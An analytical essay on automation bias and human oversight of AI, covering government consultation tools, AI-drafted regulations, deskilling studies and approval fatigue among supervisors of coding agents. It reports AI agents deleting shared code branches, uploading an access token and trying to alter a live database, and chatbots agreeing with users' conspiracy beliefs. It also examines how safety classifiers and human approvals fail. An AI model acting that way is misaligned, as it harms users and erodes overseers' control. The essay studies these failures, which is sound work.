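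| Evaluation | Did people see the tool's labels first? | F₁, tool and person | F₁, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Independent Water Commission | Yes | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits, main responses | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport, live pilots | Yes | 0.93 | Not reported |
| Transport, blind test | No | 0.75 | Not reported |

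The humans whose results were compared with those of the AI tool Consult had been asked to correct Consult's answers. The BBC's *AI tool put to test sifting public views on botox and fillers* reported that they had been set the same task as Consult and that the results were "nearly identical".

### Agreement with a shared draft

In the largest of these evaluations, reported in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to proposed changes to disability benefits. A single reviewer left Consult's labels unchanged 73 per cent of the time, while two reviewers gave identical labels 65 per cent of the time. The Incubator concludes that Consult's labelling is at least as good as a human process.

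That doesn't follow, because both reviewers had started from Consult's labels. If two people each change the labels on a random 20 per cent of responses, each will agree with the tool on 80 per cent, but they will agree with each other on only about 64 per cent. As long as reviewers seldom changed the labels, they would agree with the tool more than with each other, however bad its labels were.

The reviewers who checked Consult's labels for the Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, often disagreed with each other. One group made no changes to the labels on 64 per cent of responses and the other made none on 69 per cent, according to *Insights*. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that at least one group agreed with the tool on almost 83 per cent of responses, and that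 the groups agreed with each other on 55 per cent. If these figures cover the same responses, both groups accepted the labels on about 50 per cent, both changed them on about 17 per cent, and only one group changed them on the remaining third. Some of the responses in that third may have had two defensible readings. On the others, either one group missed an error or the other changed a correct label.

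The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) is more informative because it includes a blind test. People labelled responses to 11 questions without seeing the tool's output, and the tool's F₁ score against their labels was 0.75. In live pilots on seven other questions, researchers corrected the tool's labels, and its F₁ score against the corrected labels was 0.93.

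Anchoring on the tool's labels may explain some of this gap, but the questions also differed, and paid online workers labelled most of the blind data. F₁ averaged 0.82 on the three blind questions that the department's own researchers labelled.

Comparing the tool's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other on the same question avoids some of these problems. The department measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. On eight of nine blind questions, the tool agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, by no more than 0.05. On the ninth, it agreed with them much less, at 0.60 against 0.77. On the one live question with comparable figures, it agreed with them much more, at 0.92 against 0.75. The last two results come from only 50 responses each, but they fit the idea that people agree more with a tool after seeing its answers.

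The Department for Transport acknowledges the risk of anchoring but made checking the labels optional. Its staff spend their time reviewing the list of themes and writing the report. A reasonable argument for this is that people choose whether to answer a consultation, so the exact number who raise a point is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. The department already tells officials to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving a percentage. But a promise that officials will always review the sorting is no longer true of every tool in use.

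The evaluators also looked for bias against particular groups. The Incubator found that reviewers changed Consult's labels about equally often for disabled and non-disabled people. But reviewers who deferred to the labels equally for both groups would have produced the same result even if Consult had been less accurate for one of them. The Department for Transport's test is stronger because people labelled its data without seeing the AI's labels. The department found no consistent pattern of lower accuracy for any group, but it tested only three questions, and its participants were paid members of an online panel that included very few people without qualifications.

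### Views that fit no theme

An official who approves a list of themes also decides which views the later counts can show. In the Scottish test, both Consult and the officials could label a response "Other" if its point was missing from the list. Consult used this label 47 times and the officials used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed Consult's label saying that the person had given no reason.

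The officials later decided that most of these points had been in Consult's original long list of themes. They thought they should have trusted that list more and changed it less, and advised other departments to do so. They may be right, in which case some of their edits were false overrides. But they reached this view by rereading the responses beside the tool's list, which could also have anchored their judgment.

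Makinson and colleagues argue that the corrections hardly mattered, because the themes kept nearly the same ranking. They say the top three themes on one question were unchanged, but the first two had swapped places. Consult counted 318 mentions of the leading theme and 277 of the second. After the officials' corrections, those counts were 250 and 329, so a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have heard a different answer.

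Rare points are easier to miss. The Department for Transport asks officials to read a random sample of responses and look for missing themes. In its example, reading 120 of 5,000 responses gives officials 95 per cent confidence of seeing every theme that at least 5 per cent of people raise. But if only 25 people point out a legal flaw, there is about a 55 per cent chance that the sample includes none of them. The tool searches separately for rare themes, so officials depend on it most for the themes their own check is most likely to miss.

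The department's developers had hoped to use the model's confidence to flag doubtful labels, but that confidence was almost total for every label they tested, including those that reviewers rejected. Users instead get a margin of error for how often each theme appears. This margin comes from resampling the labelled responses, so it reflects chance variation in who responded, not labelling errors.

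### Drafting rules

The US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to draft federal regulations, according to ProPublica. Its general counsel told colleagues that the department didn't need perfect or even very good rules, saying "We want good enough." *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026), a summary of ProPublica's reporting, describes a demonstration in December 2025. Gemini produced a draft rule in minutes, but the output often lacked legally required text.

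The agency's own staff are assumed to be the first check, and they would have to notice what the draft leaves out. The public can then comment on a proposed rule, and courts can review the final one. But *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that agencies are also developing tools to sort those comments. If an engineer writes in to say that a braking distance is wrong, the tool might file the comment under "technical concerns" with 400 others, and the official who could correct the error might never see the comment.

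The same article mentions a Treasury tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the repeal documents. An official who checks only the tool's list can take a useful rule off the list, but won't see a harmful rule that the tool missed.

### Choosing grants to cancel

The assumed check failed more clearly at the National Endowment for the Humanities, an American agency that funds museums, libraries and research. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used ChatGPT to find grants connected to diversity, equity and inclusion. Among the grants it flagged was one for $349,000 to replace a museum's heating and cooling system, which DOGE then cancelled. *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports this from court documents.

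A federal court found in May 2026 that DOGE staff had effectively controlled the cancellations and overridden the recommendations of the NEH's leaders, according to the law firm LCW. Nathan Cavanaugh, one of the DOGE staff, had testified that the head of each agency made the final decision, according to Good Morning America. The court ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices. The case covered more than 1,400 grants, according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, and the judge held that using AI did not excuse unconstitutional conduct.

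This is poor evidence of automation bias. The DOGE staff had first searched for words such as "equity" and "inclusion", so they already wanted to cut such grants before they saw ChatGPT's answers. The software may have changed which grants they cut, as the heating system suggests. Reading its output more carefully would have prevented some mistakes, but would not have given DOGE the legal authority it lacked.

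Scholarly associations exposed the process by suing and questioning the staff under oath. They could sue because the grantees knew they had lost their grants, whereas people aren't told when their consultation responses are put under the wrong theme.

### Briefing ministers and legislators

Redbox, a British government chatbot that summarised documents and drafted briefing notes, had 5,330 official users at its peak. The official who reads a note before it reaches the minister is assumed to check it. The UK government says that Redbox helped officials work more efficiently, and that a trial of Microsoft's Copilot suggested Copilot could save each official two weeks a year. Neither claim concerns whether the notes were accurate or whether ministers decided differently after reading them.

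To find out whether AI advice changes policy decisions, a researcher would have to give officials or legislators advice from a language model and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who didn't get it. The Dutch civil servants in the earlier experiments judged individual cases, not policy. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) is closer in subject, since it compares language models' reasoning about Romanian bills with the bills' official statements of reasons. But it doesn't test how the models' advice affects legislators' decisions.

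*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) has the more useful design. Survey participants discussed some policy proposals, such as extending Medicare to all Americans, with a chatbot for at least three minutes before saying whether they supported them. They judged other proposals without a chatbot. The same method would work with legislators' staff, though they usually know more about a bill than survey participants and have a party line to follow.

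### References to research that doesn't exist

Official reports with invented references give a rare view of what got past every internal check.

| Document | Faulty references | Who found them | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House health report, May 2025 | Several nonexistent studies among 522 footnotes | The news outlet NOTUS | A corrected version the same day |
| Report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes, by one count | Outside researchers | A revised version that fixed some links |
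| South Africa's draft AI policy, 2026 | At least 6 of 67 academic citations | Journalists | Withdrawal after 17 days |
| World Bank report | Nonexistent references | Retraction Watch, which tracks faulty research | Removal, after 133 downloads |

CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* gives the figures for ENISA and South Africa, and Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references* describes the World Bank case. In all four cases, outsiders found the faults after publication. Staff may have caught many other faults before publication, and those would not have made the news.

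AI may not have caused every fault. ENISA's count includes references that were wrong in other ways. South Africa's communications minister called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation", according to Scroll.in, and promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. The Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI* reports that some links in the White House report contained a marker that points to OpenAI's software.

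A false reference doesn't always mean AI changed the policy, because the writers may have settled on a claim first and looked for support later. The White House report said that doctors overprescribe a type of asthma drug in 25 to 40 per cent of mild cases, and cited an article that doesn't exist. According to PolitiFact's *MAHA report AI fake citations*, the supposed lead author called the claim an overgeneralisation of his research. The corrected report dropped the figures but still said there was evidence of overprescription.

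### Reading more and seeing less

The best argument for using AI in policy oversight is that it can read more than any staff could. Caputo describes an American air pollution standard that took three years to revise and drew 700,000 comments. At the Scottish reviewers' pace of 23 seconds per comment, one person would need about 4,500 hours just to check the labels on all of them. Caputo argues that AI could let courts, Congress and the public question records of this size and test the assumptions behind an agency's decision, not just confirm that the agency followed the right procedure. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) adds that officials can use a model to challenge their own interpretations and reveal their biases.

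Researchers who list themes by hand often read only 100 or 200 responses, while the Department for Transport's tool processes all of them. In a blind test, the tool found 75 per cent of the themes on the human lists, and half of the themes it proposed weren't on those lists. Some of the extra themes may be real concerns that people had missed, and others may be trivial or invented. The department didn't separate the two kinds, so the test can't show how much the tool added.

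The case against these tools is that overseers will see only what the tool shows them. In a consultation with 800 responses, *Insights* reports, officials still had to read every response to write their report, so they could notice what the tool had left out. With 50,000 responses to the Water Commission, experts spent 22 hours checking the tool's results. At 23 seconds per response, they could have checked about 3,400, or 7 per cent. The Commission's team did read the responses from stakeholder organisations in full, so an unusual problem was more likely to be missed if a member of the public raised it than if an organisation did.

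Using a second AI to check the first may not help if both overlook the same things. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* describes how failures can compound when the politician, the AI adviser and whoever evaluates the advice all have limited understanding. As a remedy, Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards. But a poor tool could pass the audit if the standard were agreement with reviewers who had already seen the tool's labels and tended to defer to them.

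The evaluations above mostly measure agreement, time and satisfaction. The Department for Transport estimates savings of £1.5 million to £4 million a year, and all 15 users who answered its survey said they would recommend the tool. The UK government says Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. But none of these evaluations measured whether using the tool changed the policy advice that officials gave. Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that agencies may track speed while ignoring a gradual loss of vigilance.

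The Department for Transport also used its tool in a different order for a consultation on the railways. Officials analysed the responses themselves before seeing the tool's answers, then compared their themes with the tool's. This let them look for points they had missed, but they still had to do all the reading.

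## Long use, loss of skill and the approval of AI agents

Officials stay in practice at analysing consultations if they do their own analysis before opening the tool. If they only correct the tool's labels, they may slowly lose the skill. A week-long evaluation would be too short to detect that loss, and most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or less.

A person who uses a decision aid for a long time may pay less attention to its output, lose some of the skill needed to judge it, or let the system do more without asking for approval. Suppose a judge catches 60 of every 100 errors a system makes in her first year with it, and 30 of every 100 in her third. If she has stopped reading closely, researchers could detect this by comparing how she handled early and late cases that contained known errors, and by recording which pages she opened. Her catch rate should also recover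 after a break or when more is at stake.

A judge who has lost skill will do worse even when she tries hard. To show that loss, researchers have to test her without the system, before and after she has a period of using it, alongside judges who never had it. Alternatively, the court may have begun to release low-scoring defendants automatically, so that half the errors no longer reach her. She may then be as careful and able as ever, and to find the change researchers need the court's settings and the outcomes of the cases she never saw.

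Time doesn't always work in the system's favour, since the risk score in Virginia lost influence over judges as the years passed.

### Testing people after the aid is gone

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. Doctors there found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they did without its help in the three months afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

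Testing people without the aid, before and after, is the right approach, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have been busier, because the number of colonoscopies in the data rose from 795 to 1,382. They found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the 734 colonoscopies they did with the software, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either they had lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the pace of work.

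Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark one. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a review, describes operators who rely on an automated output instead of searching for information themselves. Budzyń and colleagues' detection rates could reflect either a habit like that, which might disappear after a few weeks without the software, or a lost skill, which would need retraining.

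People can do worse when an aid is removed, even if they haven't used it long enough to lose a skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments in which about 1,222 people worked on fractions or reading comprehension with or without an AI assistant. The assistant made people faster and more accurate. When the researchers took it away without warning, the people who had used it skipped more questions and got fewer right than those who had never had it.

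The skipped questions suggest that people became less willing to make the effort, since they would not have forgotten how to add fractions during an online experiment. Suddenly losing the AI's help may also have annoyed some of them. If an agency's staff struggled on the day its software failed, the agency could easily mistake the same reaction for a loss of skill.

Mansoor, in *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds*, reports on a longer study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For four weeks, researchers tested whether 67 people could tell real pairs of news headlines and images from fake ones. AI assistants helped people spot the fakes, but relying on them too much could weaken people's ability to do so alone. The sample is small. Participants may also tire of judging headlines by the fourth week, so such a study is most convincing when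 some of them work without AI throughout.

New recruits, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a three-month study of chess clubs in which students who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved by 30 per cent, while those who got help only when the system provided it improved by 64 per cent. Both groups had a tutor, so the first group's smaller gain came from how they used it. Allegheny County's call workers had learned to read family records before the screening tool existed, but their successors will learn with a score on the screen. A test for lost skill would miss any resulting weakness, because the new workers would have no earlier, higher level of skill to compare against.

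### Errors that follow a run of good answers

Loss of attention is easier to study in an experiment, because the researcher can make a reliable system start failing. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions for a task, the answer, or both. In a later summary for policymakers, Spatola reported that formats built for speed, especially those that gave direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When a chatbot then began to give wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

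Critics of human review have a similar worry. An agency usually tests a tool when it is new and staff are still curious about it, then expects them to be just as vigilant two years later. Spatola's sequence of good answers followed by bad ones is closer to ordinary use than an experiment in which half the advice is wrong from the start.

But people partly choose how much to rely on a chatbot. Those who relied on it most may have found the task hardest, in which case they would have missed more errors anyway. The comparison between formats is therefore more reliable than the one between heavy and light users. It is also more useful to an agency, which can choose whether its software shows staff an answer or the steps towards one. In other experiments, Spatola found that human expertise still swayed people more than an algorithm's did, which fits the Dutch experiments.

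### Agents that ask before they act

A reviewer decides once whether to accept a risk score, but may have to approve each of the many steps in an AI agent's task, such as searching files, running commands and sending messages. Nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public interface are in software engineering, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Most knowledge about supervising agents therefore comes from programmers.

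Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked by default for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users tend to stop paying close attention to what they are approving because they click "approve" so often, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. This matters because, according to the company's internal incident log, agents have deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token, and tried to alter a live database.

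*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that a programmer who supervises an agent has to check both the code it produces and the actions it takes. The effects of an action may never show up in the code. An agent could delete somebody else's files and then hand over a flawless program, and even a careful reading of the program would not reveal the deletion.

Approval prompts often give users too little information to judge a request. In most commercial systems they show a raw command on a single line, and some ask only whether to allow "this action", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but authorises whatever the file contains. In the same paper's analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, weak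 user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do, so even a careful user would have had trouble judging it.

### What 97 per cent approval means

By August 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them before starting work.

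The 97 per cent is an agreement rate, and most of the commands were probably safe. The contrast with plans suggests that people do push back when they are given something readable while changing course is still easy. It isn't proof, because people may reject a plan after thinking of a better one, without having caught an error.

Anthropic therefore measured the catch rate directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm, gave them a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. A classifier, an automated check built to block harmful actions, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

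| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The table is calculated from Anthropic's totals, and its right-hand column matters most for judging the value of a human safeguard. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Adding a person to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

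Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue probably explains part of the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who click fastest get through the most prompts, and they may have been careless from the beginning.

The testers were also working on somebody else's code, and programmers might look harder at a command that could wipe out a week of their own work. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer its classifier, which lets the agent run for longer. Its earlier tests of the classifier gave less favourable results. The classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and Anthropic wrote that switching to it was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by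 hand. The test with 1,053 people suggests that few users are that careful.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

As users gain experience, they let the agent do more. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's data, reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users who have had roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

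Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This can be better supervision, because a person who isn't answering prompts has time to watch where the work is going. Interrupting also takes a deliberate decision, whereas someone who has already approved dozens of steps may approve the next one without thinking.

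Automatic approval can also be worse than reviewing each action. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. A user who reviews each action before it runs, with the testers' average vigilance, stops one or two of the harmful ones. A user who lets the agent run but watches it might stop five, if those five unfold slowly or can be undone. A user who lets it run and goes to a meeting stops none. The usage records would show automatic approval for the last two users alike, and even the one watching may not react in time to stop the agent from deleting a database.

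Only some interruptions were corrections. Users interrupted to supply missing context or correct the agent in 32 per cent of cases, and because it was slow or had frozen in 17 per cent. If those shares hold for experienced users, they corrected the agent in about three turns out of 100. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more often than people stopped it. Supervision then depends partly on how reliably it stops when it needs help, and a user who assumes that no questions means no problems may make the same kind of omission errors as Skitka's students.

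These figures also compare users with different numbers of sessions rather than following the same people over time, and some of the newcomers will give up before they become experienced. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the interruption rates cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone among them who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day, and may have trusted agents from the start.

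Approval settings can stay in place after the mood in which someone chose them has passed. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users who run Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such choices. How closely the practitioners checked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and the time they had. The first three can be good reasons to check less closely, but a deadline does not make a command safer. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

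Setting limits in advance doesn't reliably solve this. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than asking them to approve each action or leaving the decisions to an automated reviewer.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the classifier unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. Any fall in manual approvals after that date will therefore reflect both users' growing trust and the vendor's choice of default.

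### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 400 people over seven months of 2025 as they reviewed code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Agents submit proposed changes there, and a human reviewer approves them, comments or asks for revisions. Each person had reviewed at least ten such proposals, and the study covered 11,429 reviews in all.

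| | Earliest tenth of each person's reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient overall. The agents' proposals didn't get shorter either. Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers learned that the agents deserved more trust, they were clearing a growing backlog, or they had stopped checking properly. They favour the last, mainly because the people whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect as deeply as before.

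That argument is weaker than it sounds, because reviewers comment mostly when they find something to criticise. Better code would therefore produce more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers paid the same attention. Even a reviewer who did look less closely might be responding sensibly to rarer errors, as the incentive account predicts. Yu and colleagues' one good reply is that approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with calendar time, whereas improvements to the agents should have reached everyone at about the same time. But each reviewer's experience grew as time passed, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, which leaves little data for separating the two effects.

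The median time from proposal to review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of that time was probably spent waiting, though nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading. Nobody measured how many faults were in the code either, so it is not known whether reviewers caught a smaller share of them. Yu and colleagues call this missing measurement a crucial gap.

### Conversations in which people hand over judgement

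People whose job isn't to supervise AI can also hand over their judgement to it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. One AI model filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", on their potential to distort a person's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the conversations.

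Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were a hundred million conversations daily. In some of these, the chatbot agreed with users that they were the target of a conspiracy. In severe cases of the other kinds, people left moral questions to the chatbot or repeatedly asked it for decisions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

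The grades are approximate. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a difference of one level could mean that the model chose "severe" where a human chose "moderate". The grades also describe potential harm rather than actual harm. Signs that somebody had taken up a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues regard that figure as a minimum, because people seldom come back to tell a chatbot how things turned out.

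In a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were lower where people showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret, but higher where they had come to believe something false. Users can report this harm in a satisfaction survey only if they have noticed it, which is a reason to give less weight to user surveys like the transport department's.

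Such conversations became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, since the mix of users who leave ratings may have changed. They looked at each conversation separately, so they also can't show whether any one person deferred more over time. They distinguish handing over judgement from losing a skill. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no worse off by their definition. A reviewer who loses a skill could be worse off, because it may be the skill needed to notice the system's error.

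### Does supervising weaken the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, combine many of these findings into one argument. They argue that agents produce more plans, logs and requests than a person can follow, so people begin to approve without thinking. They also argue that long use of AI weakens the knowledge and critical habits that supervision requires, leaving the supervisor least prepared when a rare, serious failure occurs. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever a tired person will approve. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

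| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Agents produce more than a person can follow | Data, mostly interviews and accounts from programmers |
| People approve without weighing the request | Data, including Anthropic's test with planted commands |
| Long use of AI weakens skill and critical thinking | Data, but from other tasks, such as writing essays |
| Supervising agents weakens the ability to supervise them | Analogy with operators of older automation, as in Bainbridge |
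| Training on weak approvals makes agents harder to supervise | Conjecture, with related evidence from chatbots |

The argument is weakest where it applies findings about using AI to supervising it. Someone who lets a chatbot write an essay gets no practice at writing, but someone who reviews an agent's code still practices reading code. Whether that is enough to preserve the skill has to be tested, and neither Yu's reviewers nor Anthropic's testers took a test without the agent. Bainbridge's operators are a fair warning, but they mostly watched a process that ran smoothly, whereas an agent may interrupt its supervisor hundreds of times a day. Too many requests could dull attention, as could too few, though for different reasons.

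The conjecture about training has been tested indirectly. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts meant to get a chatbot to take over someone's judgement, then had a standard preference model pick the best of up to 32 answers. The share of answers that took over the user's judgement barely changed. This counts against a strong version of the feedback loop, though the test used chat answers and not an agent's requests for approval. The result isn't reassuring either, because the preference model did not discourage such answers.

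One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in advance, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. This explains why adapting would be hard, but not why it would fail. Experienced users of Claude Code have already changed how they supervise, though it isn't clear from the records whether they got better at it.

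Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but say that readers need the same skills that are fading to use an explanation, and that no screen design makes up for an exhausting shift. The default judgment assistant in Los Angeles supports the objection, because law students who could open the highlighted passage caught most of the assistant's errors. But the students were fresh and reviewed only 12 cases each.

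The last objection is that well-designed agents will stop needing supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, and that ratings from inattentive users are a poor way to develop such agents. They don't fully answer a more modest version of the objection, in which a second system does the routine checking. Anthropic's classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and its catch rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. But if the classifier handles everything else, those people will have had little recent practice at reviewing.

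## Tests of ways to keep reviewers independent

An agency can try to keep its reviewers alert by changing when they see a system's advice, what form the advice takes, or how the office organises the work. Researchers have run experiments on most of the changes to timing and form. The organisational measures come mainly from other fields, such as airport security, and there is much less evidence on how they work with AI.

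Experimenters usually report both over-reliance, where people follow wrong advice, and under-reliance, where they reject right advice (false overrides). A design that reduces over-reliance can still leave people making more mistakes overall if it causes too many false overrides.

### Deciding before the advice appears

A judge who writes down an initial decision before seeing the risk score has to look at the file, and the score can't anchor that decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two similar ones on 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in three meals out of four. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.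 Buçinca and colleagues call these delays "cognitive forcing", a term from medicine for measures such as checklists that interrupt quick, habitual judgement.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately chose the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. The forcing designs raised this to 27 per cent. But people with no AI got 49 per cent of the same meals right, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

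Over all the meals, people were about as accurate with the forcing designs (57 per cent) as without them (56 per cent). These averages imply that when the AI was right, the forcing designs lowered people's accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent. That drop could be chance, but it would explain why catching more errors brought no overall gain. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from the AI's errors. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than a compulsory wait.

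Later experiments have been no more encouraging about overall accuracy. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photos showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. In one experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the AI's answer on the screen. For other pairs, they first decided alone, then saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could change their minds. The table is calculated from the shares reported in the paper.

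| | AI's answer shown at once | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI's errors caught | 72% | 62% |
| AI's right answers overridden | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Wrong final decisions | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The difference in overall accuracy could be chance. The catch rate was lower because in about a quarter of the AI's errors, the person's first answer was wrong too, so nothing appeared on the screen to prompt a second look. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. That may be true of the cases in which people saw the advice, but across all cases in this experiment, over-reliance rose and under-reliance fell. An agency that tried this design would do better to show the advice every time.

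People can find it hard to tell good advice from bad even when they answer a question themselves before seeing the advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic and estimation questions, saw a language model's advice, and answered again. The researchers added a disclaimer to the advice, highlighted uncertain passages, or left the answer implicit. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally didn't help people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. In some contexts, people became more confident after following wrong advice or rejecting right advice.

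Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice may add little time. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) found that radiologists who had to make a provisional decision first took no longer over their cases, though they considered the AI less useful. Deciding first also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice, and the Mississippi court had no such record.

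### Explanations that are quick to check

In the meal experiment, the people who caught only 8 per cent of the AI's errors all had explanations on their screens. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes its author's own research, in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations over several rounds, even when they received an explanation of how it worked. According to Romeo and Conti, explanations that are too technical, too demanding or too simple can all reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI.

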